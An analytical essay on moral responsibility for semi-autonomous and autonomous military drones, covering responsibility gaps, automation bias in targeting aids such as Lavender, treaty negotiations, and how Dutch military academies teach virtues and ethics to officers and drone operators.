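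Royakkers and Olsthoorn worry that the equipment used to operate a semi-autonomous robot may undermine the control that makes its operator responsible. Responsibility seems easy to assign in this case because the operator approves each shot, but they think it is where writers on responsibility have overlooked the most.

The problem starts with an attempt to help remote operators, or "cubicle warriors", who can suffer stress from what they see on screen, such as a war crime they cannot prevent or civilians they have killed. They also move between combat and family life. One operator quoted by Olsthoorn and Royakkers described directing attacks for twelve hours, then making the short drive home and talking to the children about their homework.

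Some people have therefore proposed screens that show abstract images instead of real ones. These would probably reduce stress, but they would also make it easier to see the enemy as less than human, which psychologists such as Albert Bandura associate with worse conduct. In the extreme case, operators might kill real people while believing they were playing a game. They would then not be acting knowingly, and the blame would shift to whoever ordered the screens.

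Software can also give moral advice. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has worked on an "ethical governor", a program that checks proposed attacks against the laws of war. It might warn an operator that the people in the picture are civilians. Critics reply that these laws need interpretation and don't always give a ready answer. Mary Cummings, an expert on automation, fears that the program would become a "moral buffer", allowing operators to tell themselves that the machine had decided.

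A warning not to fire seems fairly harmless, since an operator loses little by being stopped from committing a war crime. The danger is that operators who have grown used to the program may take the absence of a warning as permission to fire and stop checking for themselves.

This becomes more likely as operators move from controlling robots to monitoring them, stepping in only when something goes wrong. Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite research that found people are more likely to go along with unethical or harmful decisions when they believe they have little control. They infer that we could no longer reasonably hold such an operator responsible. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus disagrees. He argues that an operator must still take adequate steps to find out the relevant facts, and is negligent if he relies blindly on the machine. Leveringhaus seems to be right, at least where the operator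 has time to check, because "knowingly" includes what people ought to know.

The fear that distance itself makes killing easy has held up less well. In support of it, Olsthoorn and Royakkers in 2011 cited the Milgram experiments on obedience, in which people found it easier to be cruel to someone whose face they could not see, and an operator who compared his job to a video game. But Peter Lee, who has studied British Reaper crews, wrote in 2012 that physical separation does not automatically cause emotional disconnection. The crew of a Tornado, a fast manned jet, may be more disengaged flying low over the enemy than a Reaper crew watching from afar. By 2021 Olsthoorn agreed, and cited his own earlier work as an example of the older view.

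Tine Molendijk, an anthropologist at the academy who also holds a chair at Radboud University, makes a similar point about small drones flown with video goggles. She says in Radboud University's *Even with AI-controlled weapons and unmanned drones, warfare remains human work* that soldiers in an average firefight in Afghanistan saw flames in the mountains but not exactly whom they were killing. A pilot with goggles follows the target until the two are practically side by side. She thinks drones have a humanising effect, and that their pilots can no longer justify killing by saying "it was him or me". Long-range operators report post-traumatic stress less often than soldiers who fought on the ground, but they report trauma complaints at least as often as fighter pilots do. It is not yet known whether they are more prone to moral injury.

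This evidence strengthens the case against abstract screens. If detailed pictures are what keep operators emotionally connected to the people they kill, replacing the pictures would cause the detachment that Lee did not find. The evidence doesn't prove that drone crews make better decisions, since someone can be upset by a killing and still have been careless about it.

### Normally, but not always

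At the end of their chapter, Royakkers and Olsthoorn say that we can still assign responsibility, even for learning robots, and that it normally lies with the commander. In the next sentence they concede that responsibility gaps "cannot always be avoided".

The two claims are compatible, because what is normally true can have exceptions. Sparrow allows exceptions too, since he accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find someone responsible. The philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Royakkers and Olsthoorn follow here, argues that rare killings for which nobody is responsible do not justify a ban, since in civilian life we expect only due care. Sparrow could accept this. The two sides disagree about how often such killings would occur, and neither offers an estimate.

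Royakkers and Olsthoorn also write in the conclusion that nobody can have sufficient control over learning robots or foresee the consequences of their actions, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They may only be restating the critics' worry, but they do not reject it. By their own test, nobody would then be responsible for what learning robots do, and responsibility gaps would be the norm. They could reply that the commander is responsible for deploying the robot, but Sparrow asked who is responsible for the killing, and this does not yet answer him. Their case is convincing for robots that do not learn, which is as far as they took it in 2014.

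Royakkers and Olsthoorn's remedy is to agree beforehand on who answers for what. Merel Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) treats responsibility for robots as the outcome of continuing negotiations among the people involved. Royakkers and Olsthoorn also want governments to license autonomous robots only after thorough testing. They admit that sharing responsibility widely creates the "problem of many hands", where it is very difficult to tell how much blame each person deserves.

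*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and blames any accountability gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not on the technology. That seems right when an army buys a robot it cannot control, but holding the army responsible for the gap does not identify a person who is responsible for the death.

### Twenty seconds to check

Much of the debate has moved from robots that fight alone to teams of humans and machines, which *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes as the usual way of bringing AI into armed forces. In these teams, software may find the target while a person approves the attack.

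Researchers at the academy have argued that refusing AI's help can itself be wrong. In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) complain that the debate focuses on killer robots and neglects everything that happens before anyone fires. Military planners have more information than they have time to process, and they are prone to errors such as groupthink or clinging to the first evidence they see. AI could help them analyse terrain, compare plans or estimate civilian damage. They call it "irresponsible and unethical" to ignore this and so possibly increase the risks to soldiers and civilians.

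Meerveld and colleagues differ less from Royakkers and Olsthoorn than the title of their paper suggests, because they want humans to stay in control and do not defend fully autonomous weapons. They add that a commander may also have to answer for deaths that better software would have prevented. This is sound if the software does prevent deaths, but they give only examples of possible uses and no figures for lives saved. Keeping AI in a supporting role also does not solve Sparrow's problem. He had already asked whether a fighter pilot is responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft that a computer had marked as hostile.

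Two of the same researchers, Meerveld and Lindelauf, later argued in *Context is Everything* (2025) that the degree of human control should depend on the situation. In high-intensity combat, they hold, ethical and legal standards require full human control over weapons. In cyber operations, where people often cannot oversee every action, they would accept strategic oversight of predictable and traceable software. Full control is difficult in intense combat, however, because people there are under the most pressure to decide quickly.

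Molendijk's example is Lavender, a system that Israel used to generate lists of suspected Hamas militants. After the attack of 7 October 2023, the pressure to produce targets was enormous, and military personnel said they sometimes had only twenty seconds to check one. Molendijk told Radboud University that this is not meaningful human control. An officer working at that pace is in the loop and could approve 180 targets an hour, but could hardly know much about the people on the list. The commanders who set the pace knew this, or should have, and seem to deserve more of the blame.

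The Dutch government wants to keep humans in the loop. In a speech at the Vatican in August 2026, published on the government site Rijksoverheid, State Secretary Boswijk called it unacceptable to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control. If a system fails, he said, the people who "designed, approved, and deployed it" are accountable. This covers nearly everyone from designer to commander, but it does not divide the blame among them. He also asked for a clear legal framework, so that vague rules do not get soldiers who use new technology into trouble. He observed that the time between finding a target and striking it has shrunk from hours to seconds, which makes human control fragile.

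International rules on autonomous weapons are still some way off. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The following month, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, met in Geneva. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported a binding agreement, by Stop Killer Robots' count (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 21 November the parties agreed to start work towards international rules, but the United States and Russia were reluctant to make them binding (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*). The 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous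 weapons end with minimal consensus*).

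## Which virtues drone operators need, and how officers are taught

If soldiers' duty to show restraint is stronger than their duty to take risks, armed forces have to develop restraint in drone operators who sit safely in front of a screen. In 2021 Olsthoorn weighed three ways of doing so: adopting new virtues, interpreting the traditional ones more broadly, or relying on rules and consequences instead of virtues.

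Armies have always relied on rules, including absolute bans such as the one on torture. Clear rules can also turn a dilemma into what the ethicist Stephen Coleman calls a test of integrity, where a soldier knows what is right but has to do it under pressure. In research that Olsthoorn cites, Michelle Schut found that military personnel who lack such guidelines experience more moral dilemmas, which makes moral injury more likely. But rules are inflexible and often fail when nobody is watching, and soldiers who merely follow them may stop seeing what is morally at stake. Many armed forces therefore also try to build soldiers' character.

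The virtues that armed forces teach don't suit drone crews very well. Physical courage, loyalty, discipline and obedience mostly serve the organisation and its members, and do little for the villagers under a Reaper drone. The ancient cardinal virtues of courage, wisdom, temperance and justice look more promising. Of these, only courage appears on most military lists, although soldiers need the other three to exercise restraint. The four also depend on one another, since an operator needs courage to defend what is just and wisdom to avoid defending the wrong thing.

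However, a new list may be too much to ask of such a traditional organisation. In *Educating for Restraint*, Olsthoorn (2023) applied the same three options to soldiers in general and added that people have meant very different things by justice. Aristotle's version, for example, was compatible with slavery. Adding justice to a list therefore achieves little until someone specifies whose interests an operator must consider.

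### The child on the motorbike

Courage is the easiest of the old virtues to reinterpret, because most armed forces already say it includes moral courage, the willingness to uphold a principle at the risk of shame, contempt or exclusion. Olsthoorn takes an example from Peter Lee, in which an acting sergeant was overseeing a Reaper crew on her first day as a supervisor. The crew were watching a Taliban target on a motorbike, with something on the back seat that everyone else present took for a parcel. She thought, correctly, that it was a child, and she stuck to her judgement against all of them.

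The people in the room presumably agreed that a child on the motorbike would count heavily against an attack, and disagreed only about what they were looking at, so a better rule would not have settled the argument. The sergeant had to see correctly what was there and be willing to hold that view alone.

Olsthoorn adds that she would have been just as courageous if it had been a parcel, but that she might then have found it harder to speak up another time. This is true, and it is a problem with relying on courage, because a sergeant who has been wrong twice may keep quiet the third time, when there really is a child. A rule that suspends the attack whenever any crew member has a serious doubt would protect the child without requiring anyone to be brave, but it would also let some targets escape.

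Following Lee, Olsthoorn suggests that drone pilots may find moral courage easier than other soldiers do, because they are probably less exposed to peer pressure. The sergeant's case also casts some doubt on this suggestion, since she faced strong peer pressure from everyone present.

Armies may not be good at producing moral courage. On Mandeville's account, they make soldiers brave by teaching them to dread their comrades' contempt, and a morally courageous soldier has to overcome this dread. Rebera and Wood cite the psychologist Norman Dixon's observation that most men fear disgrace more than death or injury, and infer that training for courage is arguably always training for moral courage too. Dixon's observation supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If soldiers advance under fire because they fear disgrace, training that exploits this fear will not help a sergeant who has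 to contradict a whole room.

In 2015, Sparrow and the philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick disputed whether moral courage makes drone operators courageous in a military sense. Kirkpatrick argued that operators may need courage to face harms other than bodily ones. Sparrow replied that such courage is not especially martial, because operators may fight wars but do not "go to war", and kill people without engaging in combat. Kirkpatrick insisted that operators do engage in combat, so their courage is martial. Rebera and Wood call this a deadlock, and Olsthoorn finds the discussion somewhat semantic. The label may matter for awarding medals, but it matters much less for training, because operators have to learn to withstand contempt whether or not doing so counts as martial courage.

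### Loyalty and respect

Armies usually teach loyalty to the organisation and one's colleagues. Olsthoorn blames this kind of loyalty for misconduct and attempts to cover it up, and would rather have soldiers be loyal to a principle or a professional ethic. Drone operators can put local people first without getting hurt, just as doctors can with patients. Olsthoorn therefore thinks that the absence of risk, which critics hold against operators, might make them more impartial.

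This is a good argument for expecting more of operators, but it holds only if their patience endangers nobody else. Rebera and Wood point out that an operator who passes up a strike may leave allied troops or other civilians in danger. The operator then still has to choose between protecting outsiders and protecting comrades, even though the operator's own life is not at risk.

Olsthoorn cites a 2014 report on the Dutch academy by the defence organisation's integrity office, in which cadets said they were unwilling to report incidents mainly because it would be disloyal to their comrades. Most also said that once in charge, they would want their own subordinates to report incidents.

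Armed forces often limit the virtue of respect to colleagues, although it seems to cover outsiders too. The Dutch code of conduct of 2006 contained the sentence "I treat everyone with respect", but the accompanying explanation defined "everyone" as colleagues. The code that replaced it in 2018 also regulates only how military personnel treat one another.

Extending respect to outsiders can also lead soldiers to tolerate wrongdoing. In *Military virtues for today* (2021), Olsthoorn describes Western soldiers in Afghanistan who regularly witnessed powerful men sexually abusing boys. Some had been taught before deployment that they must respect local culture, which gave them a reason to ignore the abuse. Yet most Afghans thought the practice immoral, and Afghan law forbade it. Olsthoorn concludes that respect needs justice, wisdom and moral courage to correct it. This strengthens the case for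 the cardinal virtues, because the old virtue of respect still depends on them when it is broadened to include outsiders.

### The case for rules

A more basic weakness of virtue ethics is that it is largely about the person who has the virtues. Olsthoorn remarks that someone facing torture is unlikely to care about the torturer's character. Utilitarianism, by contrast, would require soldiers to take as much care over enemy civilians as over their own. Olsthoorn admits this may be too much to ask of troops defending their country, but thinks it should be somewhat easier in many armed drone operations.

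Marcus Schulzke prefers rules because they make conduct more uniform and easier to check. Rules can be too rigid for soldiers under fire, who have no time to interpret them, but remote operators get more rest and can delay an attack without being shot. Schulzke therefore thinks it is fair to give them more rules, and more demanding ones. Neil Renic, who has written on the history of one-sided killing, adds that the warrior ideal has already moved in this direction. As weapons removed danger, the ideal shifted from accepting risk to showing professional restraint and complying with the laws of war.

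Rebera and Wood reject the conclusion that rules should now dominate. They accept Renic's history but see nothing in it that prevents virtues from remaining central to the ideal. Against Schulzke, they argue that rules are clear mainly in easy cases, where a virtuous person also knows what to do. In hard cases somebody has to interpret the rule, which takes good judgement. If a rule gives a very clear answer where virtue gives a very unclear one, they would suspect that the rule is misleading.

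Their suspicion seems misplaced where rules matter most. The ban on torture is valuable because it stays clear even when a frightened interrogator can think of arguments on both sides. Schulzke also seems right that it is easier to check whether an operator followed a rule. Rebera and Wood reply that we can compare conduct with what a virtue prescribes just as easily. But investigators would first have to agree on what the virtue prescribes, and writing that down would give them a rule.

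Rebera and Wood think safer weapons disrupt the martial virtues only in degree. Like Schulzke, they would hold operators to a higher standard than soldiers on a battlefield, but they think operators still need courage, loyalty, honour and mercy. Above all, operators need practical wisdom, the ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation and to deliberate well about it. People who follow rules or weigh consequences need this ability too, so Rebera and Wood want every military ethics programme to teach it. For remote operators, it includes knowing when to doubt a computer and when to believe a subordinate.

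Mercy is the hardest of these virtues to defend, because Sparrow doubts that a video screen can convey enough of a person's humanity to allow it. Rebera and Wood answer with a case from 2023. Ukrainian drone pilots hunted Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee, up and down his trench until he came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to strike, and the one who had first made contact said, "I still felt sorry for him." Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered the pilots to take Anitin prisoner, and he was soon in Ukrainian custody.

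The case refutes the claim that nobody can feel compassion through a screen. It is weaker evidence about what armies should teach, because the laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who is clearly surrendering. A crew that knew this rule well but felt no compassion should also have spared Anitin once they believed he was surrendering. Compassion may have helped the real crew hesitate long enough to find out whether he was.

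### Character and circumstances

Olsthoorn concludes that most people are right to consider virtues, rules and consequences, and that anyone who teaches professional ethics is more or less obliged to cover all three. This is sensible advice for a syllabus, but it is less helpful to an operator whose rules permit a strike that seems wrong, because Olsthoorn does not say in general which consideration should take priority.

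He also wants operators to learn about the pressures that make people behave badly, such as stress, lack of sleep, dehumanisation and peer influence. This responds to a serious objection to character education. Many social psychologists believe that situations determine conduct far more than character does. In Milgram's experiments, many ordinary people obeyed instructions to hurt a stranger. In Philip Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. War puts people under much greater pressure than a laboratory can, so lessons in virtue might be largely wasted on soldiers.

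Olsthoorn offers two replies in *Military virtues for today*. The first is that many participants in these experiments resisted, which popular accounts tend to leave out. The second is that trained soldiers may withstand pressure better than students do. Neither reply does much to answer the critics. The first shows that people differ, but their characters may not explain the difference. The second assumes that training can make soldiers resist, which is what the critics doubt. Olsthoorn concludes only that character and situation both affect conduct, so armed forces should work on both.

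### Teaching the teachers

The academy's most ambitious attempt to put virtue ethics into practice is a course for ethics instructors. Wortel and Bosch (2011), in *Strengthening moral competence*, explained that it rests on virtue ethics, the "Socratic attitude" and "living learning". Roughly, participants question their own and other people's assumptions, and learn from their own experience and what happens in the group. The academy built the course for non-commissioned officers, who give most of the ethics instruction in the Dutch forces. Officers joined later, but the course was never meant for cadets.

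The course aims to develop moral competence. *The safety paradox in ethics training* (van Baarle, van de Braak and colleagues, 2018) defines a morally competent person as someone who is aware of their own values and those of others, recognises when a situation raises a moral question, judges it adequately, tells others what they think, acts on it and is willing to answer for it. The sergeant did most of this on her first day. Participants discuss moral dilemmas from their own working lives, in groups of 11 to 16 with two trainers. The course takes nine days, in three blocks spread over six weeks.

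For *What Sticks?* (2017), van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues interviewed participants six to twelve months after the course to find out whether it had lasting effects. They asked how participants rated the course, how their moral competence had developed and what had changed in their own teaching. Such interviews can show what people believe they learned, but not whether they now behave better. The evaluation was also not independent, because van Baarle (formerly Wortel) had co-written the 2011 article defending the course.

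In one group, ten of the eleven people interviewed said they had felt less safe to speak during the second block, and all ten traced this to one session. In that session, a participant whom the researchers call Ed described a colleague who had complained about being sent to Afghanistan, on what Ed considered an easy posting. Ed had helped to get rid of this man and was proud of it. Most of those who spoke up disapproved. The trainers called a break and moved on because a guest lecturer was waiting outside.

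Ed felt that the others had judged him for being honest, as the course had asked him to be. Another participant, who depended on Ed for a job evaluation, had decided not to tell him what they thought of his behaviour. Van Baarle and colleagues, one of whom was a trainer on the course, conclude that honesty can conflict with openness to other people's values. For drone crews, the participant's silence is more worrying than that conflict. If someone will not contradict a superior in a classroom after being explicitly invited to speak freely, we should not count on them to do so during a strike.

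### What cadets learn

To find out what future officers learn, van Loon (2020), in *Military ethics education for Royal Netherlands Army (candidate) officers*, compared course documents and interviewed 12 instructors, teachers and other experts. Van Loon was an army major studying at the academy's Faculty of Military Sciences. The amount of ethics teaching varied enormously:

| Training | Ethics teaching |
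|---|---|
| One-year officer training | 5 hours, then 18 hours |
| Four-year training, war studies or management | 5 hours, then part of a 21-hour course on leadership and ethics |
| Four-year training, military systems and technology | 5 hours |
| Captains' course | None |
| Majors' course | 21.5 hours |
| Preparation for deployment | 4 hours |

The cadets who specialised in military technology, and who may one day have to judge whether a robot is fit for use, received the least ethics teaching. They had five hours, mostly in the first two weeks, which covered the code of conduct, diversity and gender, and problems such as addiction. The captains' course contained no ethics, so an army officer could go twelve years or more with no further teaching except the four hours before a deployment.

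Other cadets learned a lot about how circumstances affect behavior. The most common topic was moral disengagement, or how people switch off their moral standards, and teachers used Milgram's and Zimbardo's experiments as cases. In teaching this, the academy was already doing what Olsthoorn recommends for drone operators. The leadership and ethics course also had a class on military virtues.

Such a class may not make anybody more virtuous. Virtues are supposed to grow through practice, but van Loon found that cadets mostly discussed cases, without any role play or simulation. Olsthoorn worries that these classes teach soldiers about virtues without instilling them, and that recruits' characters may already have formed before they enlist. Van Loon recommended building moral problems into exercises cadets already do. For drone crews, a simulated strike with an ambiguous shape on the back of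 a motorbike would be an obvious start.

Van Loon also found that teachers disagreed, sometimes within the same course, about the purpose of ethics education. Some wanted cadets to behave as the organisation expects, while others wanted them to develop as people and think for themselves. He feared that these mixed messages would produce hesitant officers. That may be too pessimistic, since a good officer has to be able to follow rules and to question them. A clearer failing is that neither of the two academy instructors he interviewed had taken the train-the-trainer course that the course guides required, or knew what it was.

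Olsthoorn concedes that we know little about what works in military ethics education. It almost certainly makes soldiers more aware of moral questions, but he is unsure whether it changes their behaviour.

Van Loon does not list drones or robots among the main topics of any of these courses, though teachers may have discussed them, for example in classes on just war. His research dates from 2019 and does not cover the initial training of navy or air force officers. Van Loon (2023), by then a lecturer in military leadership and ethics, named autonomous weapons among the developments that provoke moral debate in society. But no available course description shows that cadets study the ethics of drones or robots, so what the academy's ethicists say operators should learn remains a recommendation.
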